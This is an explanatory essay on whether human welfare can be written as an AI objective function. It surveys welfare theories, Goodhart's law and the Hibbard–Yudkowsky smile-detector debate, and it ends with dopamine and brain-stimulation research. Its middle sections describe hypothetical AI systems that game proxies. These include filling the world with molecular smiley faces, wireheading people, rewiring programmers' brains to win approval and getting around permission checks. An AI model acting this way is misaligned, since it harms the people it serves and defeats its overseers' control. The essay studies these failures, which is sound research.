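# Human welfare as a computable objective function: the proxies tried and how they fail

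## What it takes to write welfare as an objective function

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and a system that uses one searches for the outcomes with the highest numbers. Treating human welfare as a computable objective function therefore means expressing how well people's lives go as a number that a machine can calculate.

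Attempts to quantify welfare predate computers. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, valued pleasures chiefly by their duration and intensity. Because pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, economists later built "utility functions" from people's choices instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry recounts. Machine learning has revived the question because objective functions drive the behaviour of its systems. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) want flourishing to become a "governing objective function" for AI. By flourishing they mean welfare in a broad sense, a life that is good in all its aspects and not only in how it feels. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights in their formulas, and they do not offer the result as a ready-made reward function.

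Small versions of such a function already exist. *Happiness*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, describes a model that learned from human ratings to score short written scenarios for pleasantness. In one scenario, a train is heading for three people, and the narrator can pull a lever to divert it towards one. Pulling the lever scores −4.6 and leaving it alone scores −7.9, so a system that maximised this function would pull the lever.

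Computing the welfare of real people requires a theory of what welfare is, a quantity that a machine can read, and a rule for adding up that quantity across people and time.

### Three theories and a man counting grass

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts theories of welfare into three kinds, a classification that has become standard. Hedonists hold that the best life has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires, even if the person never learns that they were fulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty.

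All three theories face objections. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give someone a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real. Most versions of hedonism imply that this life is excellent. Parfit challenged desire theories that simply add up fulfilled desires. He imagined a drug that gives neither pleasure nor pain but causes a fierce craving every morning, which the user can satisfy at once from a free supply. The total of fulfilled desires rises every day, but it is hard to believe that the addict is better off. Critics call list theories élitist because they can count things as good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants them.

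A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, which would explain why the machine repels them even if pleasure is all that matters. A desire theorist can count only desires about one's life as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. A list theorist can put autonomy on the list, or count an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

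An engineer writing welfare as an objective function has to choose a theory of welfare, because different theories can score the same life differently. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics but still prefers counting grass. Suppose that the counting leaves him neither happy nor unhappy. A function based on desire gives his life a very high score, so a system using it would leave him to his counting. A hedonist's function scores his life near zero, so the system would try to make him happier. Most objective lists give him a low score for lack of achievement, so the system would steer him back towards mathematics, perhaps against his will. Philosophers don't agree on which score is right, and some accept that counting grass is the best life for him if he is informed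 and not suffering from some neurosis.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, sets out the rival theories but does not choose among them, on the ground that flourishing depends on how the elements interact. That is sensible for a research programme, but anyone writing a function that returns a single number must decide how much weight to give pleasure relative to achievement, and that decision commits them to a theory.

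### Something for the machine to read

Parfit pointed out that the main desire theories, and a hedonism that ranks experiences by preference, are purely descriptive because they appeal only to facts about what people prefer or would prefer. A list theory appeals directly to facts about value. A machine that knew enough psychology could therefore, in principle, work out welfare as a desire theorist understands it, but a list theorist would first have to tell it which facts count as good. Whether facts alone can settle that is the long-running dispute about "is" and "ought".

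Even the purely descriptive facts are hard to get at. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since childhood. He is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. His choice is easy to record, but under the more careful desire theories, his welfare depends on what he would choose if he knew all three lives from the inside, which no record contains.

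Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare. A hedonist might use facial expressions, brain signals or reports of mood. A desire theorist might prefer choices, clicks and approval ratings, and a list theorist might combine statistics on health, friendship and income. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that systems will optimise whatever is measurable, and that clicks and watch time, though easy to collect, often leave out well-being and work against it.

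### Adding up

Even with a settled theory of welfare and perfect measurements, the function has to combine all the moments of a life into one number. The psychologist Paul Bloom estimates that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments, if each lasts three seconds.

Parfit gives a reason to doubt the obvious rule, which is to add up the welfare in each part of a life. If every day with a few small pleasures adds a little, an endless life that is barely worth living will eventually have a higher total than fifty superb years. Parfit did not believe that it would be the better life. Addition also ignores order. A life that starts badly and improves can have the same total as one that starts well and declines, but some philosophers think the first is better.

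Combining welfare across people is harder still, and there are theorems about the difficulty. A thousand people at a welfare level of 90 have a total welfare of 90,000. A hundred thousand people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 100,000, so a system that maximises the total ranks the second population higher. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average avoids it but has a worse implication. Adding a thousand people with good lives, at level 60, to the thousand at 90 lowers the average to 75. Adding ten people in torment, at −100, lowers it only to about 88, so a system that maximises the average favours adding the ten people in torment.

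The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six conclusions of this sort. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied the theorem to any objective function that gives every population a number, since those numbers form a complete ranking. Eckersley argues that learning the function from human feedback does not help, because the output is still a complete ranking and the people giving the feedback hold the conflicting intuitions themselves. He would let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, but he admits that it is unclear what the system should do when it meets such a pair.

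The theorem concerns choices that affect how many people exist, but a hospital or a national survey office mostly deals with people who already exist. For a fixed population, the total and the average always rank outcomes the same way. Whoever writes the objective function must still decide how much weight to give a small gain for someone badly off against a larger gain for someone comfortable. That is also an ethical choice, but no theorem of this kind prevents it.

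### Reading a measure and steering by it

A government might survey its citizens' contentment at first only to record the answers. If it then starts paying local officials according to the results, the survey becomes a target as well as a measure, and the answers may no longer reflect people's lives as they did before. Officials now bring about some conditions because they score well, whereas the earlier link between answers and lives held for conditions that arose in other ways.

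Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise the relation between a goal and its proxy in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Let S be the set of possible states of the world. The goal G assigns each state a number for its true value, and the proxy M assigns it another number. A regulator who cannot see G picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M is at least c. Raising c is one way to increase optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score high. M and G may agree well across S as a whole but diverge among the few states above a high threshold.

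The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

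The first, *regressional* Goodhart, can arise from imperfect measurement alone. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for error in the score. A charity that uses a survey to look for the happiest villages will pick some that are happy and some that scored high because the interviewers visited during a festival. If error and real welfare both follow a bell curve and vary equally, villages that score 20 points above the average are on average only 10 points better off. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats this as the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can discount the scores. Discounting corrects the welfare estimates, but if all the scores are equally noisy, the same villages stay at the top. The damage is mild when errors follow a bell curve, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge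 errors are common enough, higher scores near the top can go with lower true value.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks in extreme ones. Cheerful people usually have good lives, for example, but the highest cheerfulness scores may come from people in a manic episode. Such failures are hard to predict from data on ordinary life, and a strong optimiser tends to produce extreme conditions.

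In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing what normally produces it. People with many friends receive many birthday cards, but if an agency mails cards to lonely people, they get more cards and no more friends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. A reward model is a network trained to predict human ratings, and its output is used to train another system. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score length itself, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

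The fourth mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires other agents with aims of their own. A care home whose funding depends on residents' reported contentment can coach the residents before the inspector arrives. The social scientist Donald Campbell stated a similar law for social statistics: the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The agent may also be the AI system being trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its 2022 models as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but says later systems might be able to.

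### What "computable" can mean

In computer science, a function is computable if some program returns the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. Welfare meets this standard almost trivially. If we had a million records of human lives and a correct welfare score for each, from 0 to 10, a program could store the million pairs in a table and look up the answer. A real machine has finite sensors and memory, so it can distinguish only a finite number of records, and a large enough table would cover them all.

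But this holds for wrong verdicts as much as for right ones. There are 11 to the power of a million ways to fill in that table, and every one of them is computable. Knowing that the correct table is among them doesn't help anyone find it. Whether the project can work depends on three harder questions: can anyone write the function, can a machine read its inputs from physical data, and can anyone check the result?

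Writing welfare as an objective function requires either a table that assigns the right value to each outcome or a rule that is short enough to state and also covers cases nobody has listed. Bentham's rule is short, while a weighted list of goods is longer and every weight needs a defence. Nobody writes the rule for a learned function, but somebody still chooses the raters, the scenarios and the question the raters answer, and those choices shape the function much as writing a rule would.

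The inputs raise a separate difficulty. A table gives identical records identical scores, so the records must include everything that affects welfare. Suppose two people believe that their friends are honest with them, and one is wrong. If their experiences are otherwise alike, a hedonist rates the two lives equally. On a desire theory, the deceived person is worse off if she wanted not to be deceived, but no record of her state of mind, however detailed, would show the deception. The hedonist has the opposite problem of needing a physical record that determines how a life feels to the person living it.

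The textbook's scores show why such a function is hard to check. The lever scenario scores −4.6, while touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger scores −6. Taken at face value, an electric shock is worse than a train hitting someone. The function may be wrong. Or the scores may reflect how pleasant each scenario is for the narrator, who gets the shock in one case and only pulls a lever in the other, in which case they don't address the question the lever scenario raises. Comparing the scores with fresh human ratings would show whether the model predicts raters, but not whether the raters are right about welfare. Researchers can also use other evidence, such as what people say about the same event years later or whether they would choose it again, but each of these is another proxy with its own errors.

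## Smiles and other outward signs of happiness

Happy people tend to smile, and a camera can record a smile. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to use smiles to make powerful machines safe. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots that obeyed laws, the first of which forbade them to injure a human. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them, so he preferred to give machines something like an emotion.

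In his design, engineers first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire this recogniser into a much more capable machine as its source of reward. The capable machine learns by reinforcement. It receives a positive signal when people look and sound happy and a negative one when they don't, and it does more of whatever brought the positive signal. It also learns to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treats those predictions as rewards.

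Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If nine people score 8 out of 10 for happiness and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number of this kind. He offered as a model a mother who values each of her children and attends to the one who needs her most.

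However, reinforcement learning normally needs a single number, and in a 2006 email Hibbard suggested rules for computing it. The machine would score the dead as maximally unhappy, combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change the number of people, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. In the example, the tenth person's death would then lower the average to 7.2.

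### Mannequins and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked Hibbard's proposal on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy the recogniser, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He added that the design would seem to work until the machine had the power to replace people.

Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine does more than chase the next reward. He argued that it also builds a model of the world, from which it would learn that happiness goes with family life, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose simple responses to milk and warmth grow into a rich attachment to its mother. As his own example of a simple value, he gave the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and said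 it had never tempted him to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

The tape recording example helps Yudkowsky at least as much as Hibbard. The recording is no use to Hibbard because he cares about his wife as well as the sound, but a machine that cared only about the sound would have no reason to refuse it. For Hibbard's proposal to work, the machine would have to learn to care about the person too, as babies appear to. Perhaps it could, but evolution has equipped babies with a great deal at birth, and the proposal does not explain how to give a machine the equivalent.

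The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. He imagined that engineers trained a network to distinguish smiling faces from frowning ones, and that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, took the network's output as its goal. He asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the story contradictory because its machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but cannot tell a smiley face from a human one, which even simple networks can learn to do.

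### Eleven labelled pictures

In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, which even a program that compares pixels can do. But Hibbard needs the machine to put the smiley face in the same class as frowns and cats, and Yudkowsky argues that training examples do not determine the boundary between the classes.

He illustrates this with two small sets of pictures. The training set contains three smiles, which the engineers label positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, which they label negative. The machine receives the second set, which has no labels, after it has become superintelligent. This set contains one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (factories that build things at the scale of molecules) and two molecular smiley faces. The table compares two rules that the machine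 might have learned from the training set.

| Pictures | "A smiling human face" | "Anything shaped like a smiling face" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: three smiles | positive | positive |
| Training: frowns, cats, boat, car | negative | negative |
| New: one smile | positive | positive |
| New: two molecular smiley faces | negative | positive |
| New: frowns, cats, galaxies, nanofactories | negative | negative |

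Both rules label every training picture correctly. So do many others, since there are 2,048 ways to label the eleven new pictures, all consistent with the training labels. More training data helps, but there are vastly more possible concepts than possible pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. A concept sorts each image into one of two classes, so the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of the number of images.

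To learn anything, a machine needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some of the concepts that fit the data over others. This bias determines which rule the machine adopts, but whether that rule is right depends on the engineers' purposes. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks might say without hesitation that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile because he knows what he wants the machine to do.

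Yudkowsky also retells a story, possibly a legend, about a network that US Army researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all the researchers' photographs correctly, including a hundred not used in training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

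Hibbard had given his best answer to this argument in the 2006 emails. He wrote that people constantly depend on classifying things as others do, and that they agree well enough to understand each other. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do, and that people agree on hardly anything more clearly than that a molecular smiley face is not a human. By then he had also abandoned hard-wired recognition. In a 2004 design, the machine keeps learning what happiness looks like and is rewarded when people agree with it.

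Yudkowsky (2006) thought that the programmers' corrections would come too late. A weak machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so it never gets feedback that they don't count as smiles. By the time it can make them, the programmers' frowns count for almost nothing against the huge number of tiny faces. He also didn't think that rewarding agreement would help, because the machine must learn to recognise agreement too, and it might end up making molecule-sized loudspeakers that play "Good job!"

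The argument from the two sets of pictures is sound, but it shows only that labels alone cannot guarantee the right concept. It doesn't show that a learner will pick the wrong one, though the image of a galaxy full of smiley faces suggests it will. A learner with a suitable bias may generalise much as people do, and language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, may have come closer to doing so. Engineers can also add smiley faces to the training set as negative examples.

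The danger grows when a machine searches for high scores. A detector that misjudges one picture in a billion would sort holiday photographs very well. But a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores well using the fewest resources. If the misjudged picture takes few resources to produce, maximising the score favours finding it and making as many copies as possible.

### A detector that makes no mistakes

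In his essay, Yudkowsky also makes an argument that does not depend on misclassification. Suppose Hibbard teaches the machine a concept that covers every human expression he would call a smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies.

The detector correctly identifies each of these faces as human and smiling, but happiness no longer causes the smiles. This is a more extreme case of causal Goodhart than the birthday cards for lonely people. More training pictures might teach the machine to reject smiley faces, but they would not help here, because it already identifies smiles correctly and the engineers have given it the wrong goal.

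The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for this kind of failure, in which a machine achieves the goal its designers wrote down, but in a way they neither foresaw nor wanted. Aliman and Kester quote two of his examples in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). A machine with the goal "Make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, and one with the goal "Make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

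Aliman and Kester reply that designers could aim for well-being as psychologists describe it, which includes engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement as well as positive emotion. A paralysed face would not satisfy that goal. But they accept that a machine could "make all people flourish" by killing everyone, since nobody would then be failing to flourish. They want the objective function to score the whole path from the present to an outcome, including how people alive now feel about it. That would count against mass killing, but it makes those people's reactions part of the measure, and their reactions can be mistaken too.

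Hibbard's machine would use voices and body language as well as faces. If it froze the smile of a terrified person, the voice might still reveal the fear. Extra signals make happiness harder to fake, but a euphoria drug could change the face, voice and posture together. The person may really feel happy, in which case a simple hedonist would have to count the result as a success. Anyone who disagrees needs a different theory of welfare, because a better detector of happiness would give the same reading.

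### The error Hibbard conceded

By 2008 Hibbard wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", which they would learn to recognise. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, written in September 2012, he acknowledged a mistake in the idea: a machine could maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He said a newer design had superseded his earlier ones. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces but called it moot now that he had admitted what he saw as the true error.

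The conceded error differs from both of Yudkowsky's arguments. A woman might want to write an opera and see more of her children. A machine could help her do both, or it could alter her brain so that she is content to sit in a warm room. If the change lasts, she has long-term life satisfaction. The machine has classified her correctly, and she feels what she appears to feel, unlike someone with a paralysed smile. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would score this outcome highly, because the objective gives no weight to what she wanted before the machine changed her.

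Hibbard is right that this defeats his 2001 design whether or not the smiley faces do, but that does not make the smiley-face objection "moot". A new design that forbids the machine to modify people would require it to recognise people and to distinguish modification from ordinary education or medicine. If it learns those categories from examples, the problem of the two sets of pictures returns.

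### The nanny with a dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and tried to dismiss this class of scenarios. The title refers to a remark by the writer Gary Marcus that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore found it incoherent that a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence means forcing this on people.

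In support of the charge, he argues that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its information is incomplete and its reasoning sometimes goes wrong. If the programmers told it that the drip was the product of a design error, the disaster would happen only if the machine didn't care. Loosemore calls this attitude the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he thinks no coherent system could combine it with knowledge of its own fallibility. In his view, an intelligent machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

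Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard in 2006 also applies here. The machine is its code, and nobody gives it that code to inspect and hand back if the code does the wrong thing. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, makes the same point with a machine that can understand human happiness perfectly well without acting on it, because its only aim is to produce tiny titanium cubes.

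This reply refutes the charge of incoherence. The nanny could be wrong about whether the drip will cause pleasure, and it should revise that prediction in light of evidence. The programmers' protests are excellent evidence of what they meant. But if the objective function scores only pleasure, what they meant doesn't affect the score, so the machine can infer it correctly and carry on. Similarly, a salesman on commission may know that his employer wants satisfied customers and still sell a pensioner insurance she doesn't need.

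Loosemore does better when he turns to how engineers might build the machine. They could add code that checks its plans against what the programmers say they intended. In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky approved of such checks but warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to consult the programmers first would do that before consulting them.

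The answer depends on how the check works. If a rule bars the machine from acting without permission, rewiring someone's brain without permission breaks that rule. If the programmers' approval only adds to the machine's score, the machine can raise its score by rewiring their brains. Loosemore's question therefore exposes a gap in the scenario, but his answer works only for the first kind of check. Engineers would still have to specify what counts as permission and make sure the machine could not get around the rule.

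Loosemore also doubts that a single explicit function will govern human-level machines. He expects them to work more like the human brain, in which many weak constraints jointly shape each decision, and he notes that this design has about seven billion working examples while the single-function design has none. A machine like that might never push a single quantity to an extreme. If so, it would be safer because it doesn't maximise a formula for happiness, which is no argument for building a machine that does. Loosemore adds that even a badly designed maximiser would convert itself into the safer kind. That doesn't follow, because the conversion would have to score well on the machine's existing objective.

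### What a face shows

Smiles are a flawed proxy for happiness even if nobody builds a superintelligence, because people smile when they aren't happy and are often happy without smiling. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) challenged the common assumption that an observer can read emotions from facial movements. It reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile.

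*Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review of research methods, reports general agreement that people smile more often when happy than when not, but describes the relationship between expressions and emotions as weak and variable. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of thirteen categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only happiness, fear and surprise with moderate reliability (the same emotion tended to produce the same expression) and specificity (other emotions tended not to produce it). Expressions of happiness may also be more consistent when acted than when spontaneous.

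Happiness also covers many feelings, and they don't all look alike. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall occasions when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Participants described these occasions alone in front of a camera, then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Software coded the facial movements in the resulting 3,541 clips. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of only eight emotions, such as elation and pleasant surprise. Nine others had different signs, such as a turn of the head for interest or a raised chin for determination, and five, including admiration, had no specific facial movement.

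People may still smile when they are interested or determined. The analysis looked for movements that went with one emotion more than with the rest, so a smile common to all 22 would not have stood out. It also left out negative emotions, so it can't show how well a smile separates good feelings from bad ones. Most of the participants were young women. Still, the pattern suggests that a machine that counted smiles would score an afternoon of jokes higher than an afternoon of absorbing work, even for someone who found the work just as pleasant.

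A recogniser that uses the whole face can do better than one that counts smiles. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an analysis of 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, which found twelve dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This supports Hibbard's hope that machines could learn to read faces with some subtlety. But the recogniser would learn how faces relate to feelings when nobody has a reason to change the faces, whereas a machine rewarded for happy faces would have such a reason.

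Hiring already gives people a reason to smile when they aren't happy. Technology Networks' *Facial expression analysis tells us little about emotion* reported that some companies were experimenting with software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews. Barrett and her co-authors objected that such software may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. An applicant who suspects that the software favours smiles can smile throughout the interview, however nervous she is.

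## Dopamine and direct stimulation of the brain

People can smile when they are nervous, but they have far less control over their brain cells. A designer might therefore score people's welfare by a brain signal that rises when things go well for them, instead of by their faces. The obvious candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells release to influence others. Many people think of it as the substance of pleasure, and Marcus chose it for the drip in his remark about the pleasure-maximising computer.

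### Rats and patients who pressed the button

That reputation goes back to an observation at McGill University. The psychologist James Olds had implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and was giving the animal quarter-second bursts of current while it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to wherever it had last received a shock. He and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats learned to press the lever with the current as their only reward.

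The effect depended on where the electrode was. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes in the midbrain and forebrain, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 points and avoided stimulation at 11, while stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on their motivation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating, stimulated themselves several thousand times an hour. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward slowed sharply after four to eight hours. When rats had to choose between food and stimulation during a short period each day, some chose stimulation to the point of starvation.

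Lever presses don't measure welfare, because a rat can keep pressing for brain stimulation while it starves. Olds at first assumed that the rats pressed because the current gave them pleasure, but they could not report their reasons.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in 1950. His best-known subject, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and depression. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part in a now notorious experiment in which Heath tried to make him heterosexual. For limited periods, Heath gave him a push-button device that stimulated the septal region of his brain. According to Heath's figures, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 stimulated himself 1,200 times in one three-hour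 session, or once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested each time he had to give the device back.

Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) adds euphoria, relaxation and confidence. But these are the experimenters' words, and Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the current itself felt good. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. Heath's earlier paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, had itself concluded that people will stimulate a brain region at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

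*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had treated her chronic pain by implanting an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations, and she began to stimulate herself compulsively. She heightened the sensation by running the current continuously at 75% of its maximum, often with short bursts at full strength, though these never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

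While the current was on, the left side of her body weakened and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities declined. At times she begged to have her access to the device limited, but always demanded it back soon afterwards. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

She did feel something pleasant, and B-19 may have too. But a machine that scored her life by how much she stimulated herself would have rated her worst days as her best. Her self-stimulation is an example of what writers on AI call *wireheading*, which means producing the reward signal directly instead of producing what it normally indicates. A system that maximises a brain signal has an incentive to wirehead people, because an electrode may raise the signal more easily and reliably than a happy marriage or an interesting job.

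### Wanting without liking

Many of the sites that rats worked hardest to stimulate lie along dopamine pathways, and in the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, believed it too until his own experiments changed his mind, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018).

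Berridge needed to measure a rat's pleasure in food separately from its efforts to get it. Newborn babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape or shake their heads at something bitter, and rats make similar movements. The experimenter puts a liquid straight into the rat's mouth and counts these movements. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the liquid, so its motivation to seek food shouldn't affect the result. Berridge calls the reactions to taste "liking" and the pull towards a reward "wanting", with quotation marks because he thinks both can occur without any conscious feeling.

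In some of the experiments, a nerve poison destroyed nearly all of the rats' dopamine. The rats lost all motivation to eat, but when sugar water reached their tongues, they showed as much "liking" as healthy rats. If dopamine were pleasure, they should have shown little or no liking.

Other experiments increased dopamine. Electrical stimulation that promotes its release made rats eat at least four times their normal amount, but they showed no more "liking" for sweet tastes and, if anything, a little more disgust. In another experiment, researchers injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of the brain's dopamine cells. The rats then worked much harder for a reward whenever they encountered a cue for it. The extra effort faded within a minute or so after the cue disappeared, even though their dopamine stayed high.

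Studies of people later found a similar split between wanting and enjoying. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want more food or cocaine, but not how much they say they enjoy it. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. When doctors in Cologne switched on an electrode in one man's nucleus accumbens, he remarked that he had never seen the city's cathedral, and he went the next day. The patients in that study reported no pleasure from the stimulation and usually couldn't tell whether it was on.

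Some patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Berridge reports that at least 15% of them, especially those on high doses, develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue hobbies, apparently without enjoying these things any more than before. The compulsions typically decline when the patient takes less of the drug, but an objective of maximising dopamine would give a machine no reason to lower the dose.

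Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*, apply the distinction between wanting and liking to addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive for months or years, so they "want" the drug more without liking it more. They also describe "wanting what hurts", an intense attraction to something that causes only pain. Researchers can induce this attraction by acting on the brain.

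Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, which has rivals that explain addiction by withdrawal, habit or poor impulse control. One rival still ties dopamine to pleasure, holding that addicts lose dopamine receptors, enjoy life less and take drugs to feel normal. Berridge replies that the loss probably results from taking drugs, and that addiction persists after withdrawal ends. The narrower claim that dopamine is not pleasure has spread well beyond theories of addiction. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, a review of brain chemistry and the sense of smell, calls the idea that dopamine is a pleasure mechanism a common misunderstanding.

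Some evidence does link dopamine to pleasure. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people L-DOPA, a dopamine blocker and a placebo in separate sessions and played them music. People enjoyed the music more on L-DOPA than on the placebo, and less on the blocker. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some pleasures, perhaps indirectly, but this doesn't make it a measure of pleasure in general.

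Other critics question whether a rat's facial expressions can reveal its feelings. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that only verbal reports are reliable evidence of one, so nobody can establish scientifically that rats feel anything. Berridge answers that nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either. He also cites an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy faces flashed too briefly to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who had seen neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it, but their ratings of their own mood did not change.

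This reply helps Berridge as a scientist but is a problem for anyone who wants to use "liking" as a measure of welfare. If people can react positively without feeling anything, a "liking" score may be high when they enjoy nothing, and hedonists value the enjoyment.

### Why a dopamine maximiser needs surprises

Research on learning suggests another role for dopamine. Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys as they received drops of fruit juice. When the juice came unexpectedly, the cells fired in a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal such as a light came before the juice, the cells responded to the signal and not to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the cells fired below their usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

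Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that this pattern matches a quantity used in machine learning, the *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

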